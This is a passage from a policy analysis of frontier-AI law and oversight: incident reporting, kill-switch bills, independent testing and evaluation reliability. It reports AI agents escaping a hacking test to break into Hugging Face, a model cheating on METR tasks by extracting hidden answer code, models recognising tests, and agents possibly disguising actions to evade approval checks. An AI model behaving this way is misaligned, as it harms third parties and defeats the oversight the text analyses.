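
However, neither law sets a minimum standard for the promises, so a developer that makes vague ones can comply more easily than one that commits to specific tests and deadlines, which prosecutors can check. A developer can also legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, though public criticism might deter it. New York's law goes slightly further, since it requires developers to describe their procedures "in detail" and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write additional rules. That office might eventually require more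 specific disclosures, but the statute does not clearly authorize it to prescribe the safeguards themselves.

### Protecting weights and containing agents

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights and to do what they said. The EU sets its own standard in *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying recital, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists accidental leaks and theft among the dangers and suggests measures such as access controls and securing the servers.

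A developer cannot tell from the statute alone how much security is "adequate" or how to achieve it. The EU therefore lets developers rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until a formal standard exists. The recommended methods can then change while the binding duty stays the same. Whether this works depends on how quickly officials and companies revise the codes and how much influence the companies have over them.

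None of these laws expressly requires a developer to test agents in a sealed environment. The American laws come closest by requiring a developer to explain how it manages risks from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A developer could promise strong containment in its framework, or something weaker.

European law covers more of what happens during development, though how much more is unclear. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. But the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. One way to reconcile the two is that a developer must manage development risks only for models it later sells. A model that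 never leaves the laboratory might then fall outside the law, however dangerous it was.

### Asking a person first

A rule could require a human to approve an agent's most consequential actions. Neither the American texts discussed so far nor the EU's duties for systemic-risk models include such a rule. SB 53 mentions a lack of human oversight only in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful supervision. The EU does require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed those rules until at least December 2027.

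A rule requiring human approval is hard to write because a model can take so many actions. Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who sponsors H.R. 9917, wrote that OpenAI's model took tens of thousands of actions during the July break-in (Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*). Approving 20,000 requests at ten seconds each would take a person about 56 hours, and that person would probably stop reading them long before the end.

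A workable rule would therefore need to list the actions that require approval. The list might include using login credentials that the developer did not issue, or running code on another company's servers. Either would have been relevant at Hugging Face. But the developer would still need software that recognized these actions and blocked them until someone approved them, and a capable agent might disguise a listed action as a series of innocent ones. Technical standards could be revised more often than a statute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one such proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act. The act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to maintain standards, with several layers of security, for organizations that use AI agents.

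### Which incidents must a developer report?

Developers are usually the first to learn that something has gone wrong, so most proposals require them to tell the government. California gives them 15 days after they discover a "critical safety incident". New York allows 72 hours from when the developer concludes, or knows enough to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The EU requires a report "without undue delay".

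The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. Under both state laws, a loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the theft heading until someone was hurt. Another heading covers harm from catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property in a single incident.

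The remaining heading covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception for evaluations arguably wouldn't cover any deception of its monitors. A prosecutor would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and didn't merely do things it failed to notice.

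The EU's definition, quoted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, is broader. It includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, even if nobody is injured. It still leaves out near misses. A developer might not have to report an agent that escaped and was caught before doing damage, even though regulators would learn a great deal from the incident. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington has proposed a framework that would fill this gap. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, it would require developers to promptly report losses of control over agents and failures of critical safeguards.

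Reporting duties can also give developers a reason not to look for incidents. California's deadline begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report. New York's "reasonable belief" standard makes it harder to ignore evidence but does not require developers to gather it. Requiring developers to keep and review logs of their agents' actions would help, though it would take time and storage.

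### The kill switch bill and the Hugging Face break-in

H.R. 9917 would require developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the department could order a company to use these capabilities. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could later go to court. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or returning to an earlier version, because a sudden shutdown could disrupt hospitals or power companies that depend on it.

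Its list of covered incidents is in some ways much wider than California's. Even if nobody is hurt, it would cover a model that conceals its actions from a monitoring system, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A minimum applies only to harm from other unintended conduct, which must cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

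But the bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exception makes sense for behavior that stays inside a test, since a developer that provokes a model into resisting shutdown has learned something useful and should not face an emergency order for it. But the Hugging Face break-in began during a structured test and spread beyond it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this problem and also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

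The bill might still have applied despite both gaps. It defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the government could argue that the agents left that environment when they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still taking part in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The government could also point out that a second model involved was already public. An emergency shutdown power should not depend on whether these arguments succeed.

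The drafters probably didn't have such a case in mind when they wrote the exception, since the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, and Lieu has since cited the break-in as a reason to pass it. They could close the gap by excluding only behavior whose effects stay inside the test, and by covering models that a company uses internally. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, already covers internal use. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before any harm occurred, but only against a danger greater than the one at Hugging Face seems to have been.

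Even a well-drafted shutdown law works only on machines the developer controls. The developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of the weights on a thief's computer, or an openly available model that thousands of people have downloaded. The law is therefore most useful if developers also secure their weights.

California considered a shutdown requirement but left it and mandatory third-party audits out of SB 53, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered research into a kill switch for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

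### Are the fines large enough?

H.R. 9917 would allow penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. That would ruin many companies, but a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day, so the daily penalty equals about 16 minutes of its revenue. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation equals about 24 minutes.

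The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, 3 percent would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. At H.R. 9917's daily rate, it would owe that much after 975 days of violation. The EU uses turnover from the preceding financial year, though, so the maximum is smaller relative to current revenue for a fast-growing company. If the developer's revenue had tripled in a year, the maximum fine would be only $650 million.

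Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught, so comparing the fine with revenue only gives a sense of scale. Suppose a law required a month of extra testing that would cost a developer $150 million. A fine of $2 million a day for 30 days would total $60 million, so the company would save $90 million by skipping the testing even if it was certain to be caught. With a maximum fine of $1.95 billion, skipping the testing would lose money on average if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum was greater than about one in 13. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so in practice the chance of being caught would have to be higher.

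H.R. 9917 has a stronger penalty, up to $20 million a day, for a company that defies an emergency order. The maximum is only 11 percent of this developer's daily revenue, but it could exceed the company's daily profit because running models is expensive. If the company kept ten cents of each dollar as profit, it would make about $18 million a day and lose money by defying the order. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and executives who ignored the court would risk punishment for contempt.

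A developer may fear losing customers more than being fined. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can restrict access to a model as well as fine its developer. If a tenth of the $65 billion in revenue came from Europe, a two-month exclusion would cost about $1.1 billion. The Commission would hesitate to restrict access because European businesses would lose the model.

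### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by 4 December 2026, almost a year after the law took effect. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, but the state's reported claims rest on older, more general laws. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the flawed testing environment.

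Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either remedy could affect the company far more than a $1 million penalty. The general laws do not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, but they give developers less warning of what they must do, and no court has yet decided whether they apply to these facts. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

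European regulators, whose powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, have begun by requesting information. The Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the security of models, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the laboratories' security failures as the first test of the new powers. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. No fine against either company was public by 4 December, but four months is a short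 time for a European investigation, so the absence of fines is weak evidence of whether any will follow.

The RAISE Act is not yet in force, and H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If he does not get one, he will have to reintroduce the bill, but he will then be part of the House leadership that sets the agenda.

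### Do regulators know enough to write the rules?

Critics of conduct rules argue that officials know too little about the models and will therefore forbid harmless things, overlook dangerous ones and take years to correct either mistake. This is a strong objection to detailed rules about methods. OpenAI itself missed the route its agents found for leaving a test, so a legislator who had tried in June to list every such route would probably have missed it too.

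Reporting duties reduce this disadvantage by making developers share some of what they know. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. It also protects employees who work on such risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities. In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents and fine developers for misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, it can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

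Someone in government still has to understand the reports. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), reported that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this work. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its new office, which should make it easier to hire qualified staff. But a few specialists will still be at a disadvantage against companies with thousands of engineers, especially when the companies write the summaries.

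Officials need less technical knowledge to enforce rules about results. They can establish that an agent broke into Hugging Face without knowing how to contain one, because the victim can supply much of the evidence. This works for harm that outsiders can see, but it does not help officials decide whether an unreleased model could design a dangerous virus, or whether a test environment will contain the next generation of agents. Someone has to examine the model and the environment before the harm occurs. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any.

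## How does mandatory independent testing work?

People often speak of testing, auditing and licensing as one thing, but a law can require any of them without the others.

Suppose a developer has promised to check whether each new model can help design a dangerous virus before its staff use the model widely. A tester gives the model virology problems and reports how well it does. An auditor reads the company's records to find out whether staff ran the promised check on time. A licensing authority uses the results to decide whether the company may release the model. Because the audit checks whether the company kept its promise, a company with a dangerous model could pass if the promise was weak, and a company with a harmless model could fail if it skipped the check.

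Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats these audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and its predecessors in California and New York. The audits make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety plan, but Illinois will learn from them that a model is dangerous only if the plan includes a test that would reveal the danger.

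California's governor has signed two bills that address the supply of AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. The original version of AB 1405, from 2025, would have registered AI auditors with the state. The original SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify the models of developers who volunteered. Neither original version required frontier developers to have their models tested.

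The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July, calls for something between an audit and a test. According to King's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, licensed private bodies would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. Assessors could therefore object to an inadequate framework as well as to a company's failure to follow it. But they could do much of this work from documents and interviews, and a sound framework is weaker evidence of safety than a test in which someone tried and failed to make the model do harm.

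### Which models, and at what moment?

Most designs use computing power to decide which models to cover. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, and counted the original training run together with any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Counting modifications matters because developers now do much of their training after the first run. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine would be covered under the bill, since the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but not under a threshold that counted only the first run. The bill also covers a company that has only started training such a model, so its duties can begin before it has a model to release.

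If the threshold no longer matches the danger, it has to be changed. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only Congress could have put it into effect, by joint resolution (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). This procedure protects developers from a regulator that keeps widening its own powers, but it would also keep an outdated threshold in force until Congress approved a new one.

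The timing of the examination matters more than the exact threshold. Before training starts, there is no model to test, so an assessor can examine only the plan: how much computing power the developer will use, what its last model could do, how it will protect the weights and where it will run the agents. In his November outline for legislation, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

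Once a model exists, a law can require a test before employees use it or only before customers do. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, takes the second approach. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This review would have come too late for the unreleased model involved at Hugging Face.

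The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed.

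Mandatory testing might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. To measure how well a model hacks, a tester has to let it try, and a law that requires such tests will lead to more of them. Somebody therefore has to inspect the sealed environment before each hacking test begins. A law that required the tests but not the inspections could increase the risk of break-ins.

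Models also need testing after release, because users connect them to new tools and people discover new ways around their safeguards. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework therefore calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, in addition to audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the FRONTIER Act, reports that the June draft of the bill would have had licensed verifiers monitor risk continuously and report to the government at least twice a year.

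### Who tests?

The American government already has a body that evaluates frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Third Way's *Check before launch*, a think-tank paper in favor of mandatory vetting, names CAISI as one of the two strongest options for carrying it out. The other is the independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to examine developers. The SAFE draft relies on government evaluators, while the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act rely on private verifiers.

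The Washington Examiner article argues for private verifiers on the grounds that the tests do not exist yet, so the government cannot simply pay CAISI to run them. If several verifiers compete, some may invent better tests. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea in 2023 under the name "regulatory markets". In their model, the government sets the outcome it wants, and licensed private regulators compete to find ways of achieving it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, praises the July FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and leaving the methods open. The government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

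Revocation works best when failures are common enough to reveal which verifiers are careless. With catastrophic risks, a verifier could approve inadequate safeguards for years before anything went wrong, and the first failure might be the catastrophe. The regulator would therefore have to judge verifiers on other evidence, such as whether a second examiner finds dangers that the first missed.

There may also be too few developers to sustain a market for private testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a policy blueprint from OpenAI, points out that the blueprint assumes an industry of private assessors that doesn't exist yet. It suggests that the government could do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. Gottheimer adds that private testers lack the security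 clearances for some of the work. A test of whether a model can help build a radiological weapon is more informative if the tester knows how such weapons work, and that knowledge is often secret.

Government testing has a different weakness, which is limited capacity. If five developers each submit four models a year and each review occupies a full team for 30 days, one team can complete about 12 of the 20 reviews. Two teams can complete all 20 if the models arrive at even intervals, but that is unlikely when developers are racing to match each other's releases. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that a compulsory government test binds developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

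A third approach requires no licenses and leaves the choice of tester largely to the market. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let evaluators certify themselves. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicted that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Developers would pay licensed verifiers too, which also raises doubts about how far anyone can rely on them.

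### What the tester sees and measures

A tester with only a customer's access can check whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack. This gives useful evidence about the safeguard but reveals little about what a thief could do with the model's weights after removing the safeguard. To test that, the tester needs a version of the model that does not refuse. If an agent does something alarming, the tester also needs logs of its actions and a record of its intermediate reasoning. To judge whether the problem will recur in the next model, the tester needs to know how the company trained this one and be able to question the people who trained it.

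The most demanding proposal, the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would have required developers to hand over code, training data, model weights and details of the architecture on request. The American AI Security Act calls for access to the model and for information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Cantwell's framework would give qualified testers whatever access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, which leaves developers room to argue about what is needed. More access produces better tests, but every extra copy of the weights could be stolen. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and machines avoids much of that risk.

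In June 2026, Anthropic published a legislative proposal that would limit mandatory testing to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei said the limit was meant to keep regulators from using their powers for other ends. The American AI Security Act is narrower, covering serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. An agent that hid its actions from its developer might therefore concern the NSA only if it could also hack.

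Testers examine at least two things. To find out whether a model could help an attacker, they set it difficult tasks and try to draw out its best performance. If it does badly on hacking tasks and the testers tried hard enough, it probably cannot hack well. To find out whether the model might cause harm by itself, they give it an ordinary task and an opportunity to misbehave, such as exposed login credentials, and record what it does. Even if the model leaves the credentials alone 1,000 times, this is weaker evidence, because it may have behaved well only because it recognized the test, or it might behave differently in a situation the testers did not think of.

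The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies may follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, already asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, examine models with systemic risk. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it leaves the decision to release with the developer.

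### Who decides, and what happens if a model fails?

After a model is tested, someone has to decide whether the result is acceptable. If a model completes 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, for example, someone has to determine whether that is too much, given the safeguards around it. In the simplest arrangement, the developer sets the limit in its own framework. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would apply the general standard of adequate mitigation. Under the SAFE draft, the government would write specific safety standards and require models to meet them. Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

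All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what happens if officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing a model, so a model would stay off the market if officials couldn't decide. Under an emergency power like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, a developer may proceed unless the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensing is safer when officials are overworked or uncertain, but it is more expensive if most models are harmless, and it gives officials more power over companies they dislike.

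The American AI Security Act combines the two and adds a deadline. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend it by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it anyway if the government missed the deadline. Developers would therefore know the longest possible delay in advance. But a review is most likely to run past 60 days when the model puzzles the reviewers, which is a poor reason to allow its deployment.

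Drafts of the FRONTIER Act have differed on who can block a dangerous product. Under the June draft, a verifier that found a product too dangerous could not block it, and a state or federal attorney general would have had to ask a court to do so. The July version let the Secretary of Commerce act directly. Fathom welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have milder tools as well, so it could make companies close gaps early instead of waiting until a catastrophe was imminent.

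Anthropic's October draft returned the decision to the courts. The Commerce Department would have to file a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. Hashim reports that the judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. In June, Anthropic had proposed letting the government itself block or deter deployment in light of an outside assessment, with protection against political favoritism. The November outline again included government authority to block unsafe models.

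As Hashim acknowledges, Anthropic had some reason to worry about favoritism, since the executive branch had already singled it out. But a federal lawsuit can take months, and a model in use may do its damage before the judge rules. A better way to meet both concerns is to let the order take effect at once and give the developer a quick appeal. A judge can then correct an official's mistake, and although the developer would lose some revenue, the public would not be exposed to the model during the dispute.

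| Design | Who examines | What has to happen before release | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Nothing under the audit duty; audits of compliance are annual, from 2028 | Nobody under the audit duty |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Evaluation of systemic risks | Developer; the European Commission under the AI Act |
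| Anthropic's June proposal | Government agency or authorized private body | Tests for four dangers | Government, in light of the assessment |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private verifiers | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests before internal use and before release; federal safety standards | Secretary of Commerce |
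| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Government approval | Regulator in the Commerce Department, by refusing approval |

The federal entries could still change. Representative Trahan released a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the text was still not public ten days later. Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the July version, has not formally joined the new one, so the SAFE draft is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. Lieu is drafting another testing and auditing bill.

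### Testing by request

American developers already submit models to the government, though no law requires it. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

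OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that the difference can be slight in practice. The company had planned to open the model to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concluded that government approval of frontier releases had become an established practice. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as a formal version of what the administration already does.

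An informal system like this can act quickly, and it delayed a release that a statute might not have reached for years. But it is hard for a developer to predict what officials will accept, or for the public to tell whether officials treated its competitors the same way. A group of senators raised this problem in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand. They wrote that many questions about the voluntary framework remained open and asked the administration to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded" framework.

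The White House accord of September added a promise of internal and external safety audits. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the administration unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, the force relies mainly on pressure to enforce the deadline. Hiring an auditor also achieves little until someone decides what the auditor may see, what standard to apply and who reads the findings. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, warns that the work is becoming more difficult. Its policy director, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press of the models: "It's getting harder to understand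 why they're doing what they're doing."

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by promising to admit embedded evaluators. The promise's value depends on how closely the evaluators' access matches an employee's. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had only six days and worked within limits that OpenAI set. An embedded evaluator could have stayed to check whether the company's repairs worked, and could have noticed problems that nobody had thought to ask an investigator to study. In November, Amodei said Anthropic had already taken many of the steps he was recommending to legislators. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also restrict or end their access, and is most likely to do so when they have found something that would cost it money. The SAFE draft would remove that choice by making the evaluators government employees with a legal right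 to be there.

### Aircraft and banks

Amodei bases his proposal for testing frontier AI on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. He argues that AI models, like airplanes, are essential to a modern economy and can kill many people if built badly. Before the FAA approves a new airliner's design, the manufacturer must show that it meets detailed standards. For example, the wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Significant design changes need further approval. Even a prototype that will carry no passengers needs the FAA's permission to fly, and the FAA limits where it can fly and for what purpose.

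The way prototypes are regulated supports the case for testing AI before internal use. An experimental agent can harm outsiders by breaking into their servers, just as an experimental aircraft can by crashing into a house. As with a prototype aircraft, a developer could be allowed to run a frontier model only in an approved environment and for approved purposes until it has passed any required tests.

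Aviation certification is less useful as a guide to the tests themselves. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing, and they have learned from a century of accidents which loads matter. Nobody knows what the equivalent of a wing's 50 percent safety margin would be for a model that might deceive its developer. A model may also act differently when someone rewords a request, whereas a wing behaves much the same way on every flight. A certificate for a model would therefore show that certain testers had looked for certain dangers and not found them. That is useful to know, but it justifies much less confidence than an airliner's certificate does.

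Bank supervision is better suited to a company that changes its models every few weeks. Large banks have government examiners who work with them all year, read internal documents and question managers. They look at how the bank handles risk in general, without approving each loan. This is close to what an embedded evaluator would do at an AI company. Representative Pramila Jayapal has taken the comparison further. Her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require an AI company to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and its executives to certify its safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. It would also require separate approval for high-risk systems before release.

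But supervisors who see a problem do not always get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors about its safety, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had identified many of the weaknesses but were too slow to use their legal powers to force the bank to act. Evaluators who work inside an AI company by invitation have no such powers and can only report what they see to people who do.

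### Do these tests slow developers down?

None of these designs requires competitors to agree on how fast to proceed. Each developer submits its own model and releases it after meeting a standard that it did not negotiate with its rivals. Schiff cited the industry's "collective action problem" as a reason for federal oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A law like his MONITOR Act would impose the same examination on everyone it covers, but a developer with better safeguards should pass sooner and gain an advantage. Under a joint slowdown, that developer might have to wait for the others.

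A compulsory test takes time, and how much it affects the pace of development depends on when in the process it happens. Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days and a test before release takes 30 days. If the company starts on the next model while the testers work, it releases its models on days 150, 270 and 390. Customers get each model 30 days later than they would without the test, but models still come out every 120 days and the technology improves as fast as before.

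The result changes if the test comes before internal use and the company needs each model to help build its successor. The company must then wait 30 days before starting the next one, so each generation takes 150 days instead of 120 and progress slows by a fifth. Amodei's November outline included a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. At that length, each generation would take this company 180 to 210 days, and it would produce about two a year instead of about three. In practice the effect would be smaller, because engineers could do part of the work with the older model while they waited.

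Failing a test can delay a developer far more than waiting for the result. If the standard requires safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build, every developer may have to stop at about the same point. This would be close to a joint slowdown, which would end for each developer when it found a solution.

The SAFE draft would also allow CAISI to slow developers directly. CAISI could limit the growth of models' capabilities or the resources companies put into development, and could require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. They consider the timetable the draft's biggest problem. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would take effect in September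 2028.

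## How far can the tests and the testers be trusted?

Showing that a model can do something dangerous is easier than showing that it cannot. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network once, and the testers confirm that it did not cheat, they know it has the ability. A failure is less conclusive, because the testers may have given the model too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions, or stopped too early. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in every 200 attempts on average. A tester who runs 50 attempts has a 78 percent chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

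A regulator needs to know how hard the testers tried before relying on a negative result. Models can also recognize some tests and may behave better when they do. G4Media's *Cred că mă testați* reported this about a model from Anthropic in 2025.

### One model, three estimates

METR's best-known measurement is the 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. A ten-hour horizon means the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours, not that it can work for ten hours without stopping.

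In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts to cheat.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
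|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ so much because long tasks largely determine the result, and the model cheated on several of them. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for some of its most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

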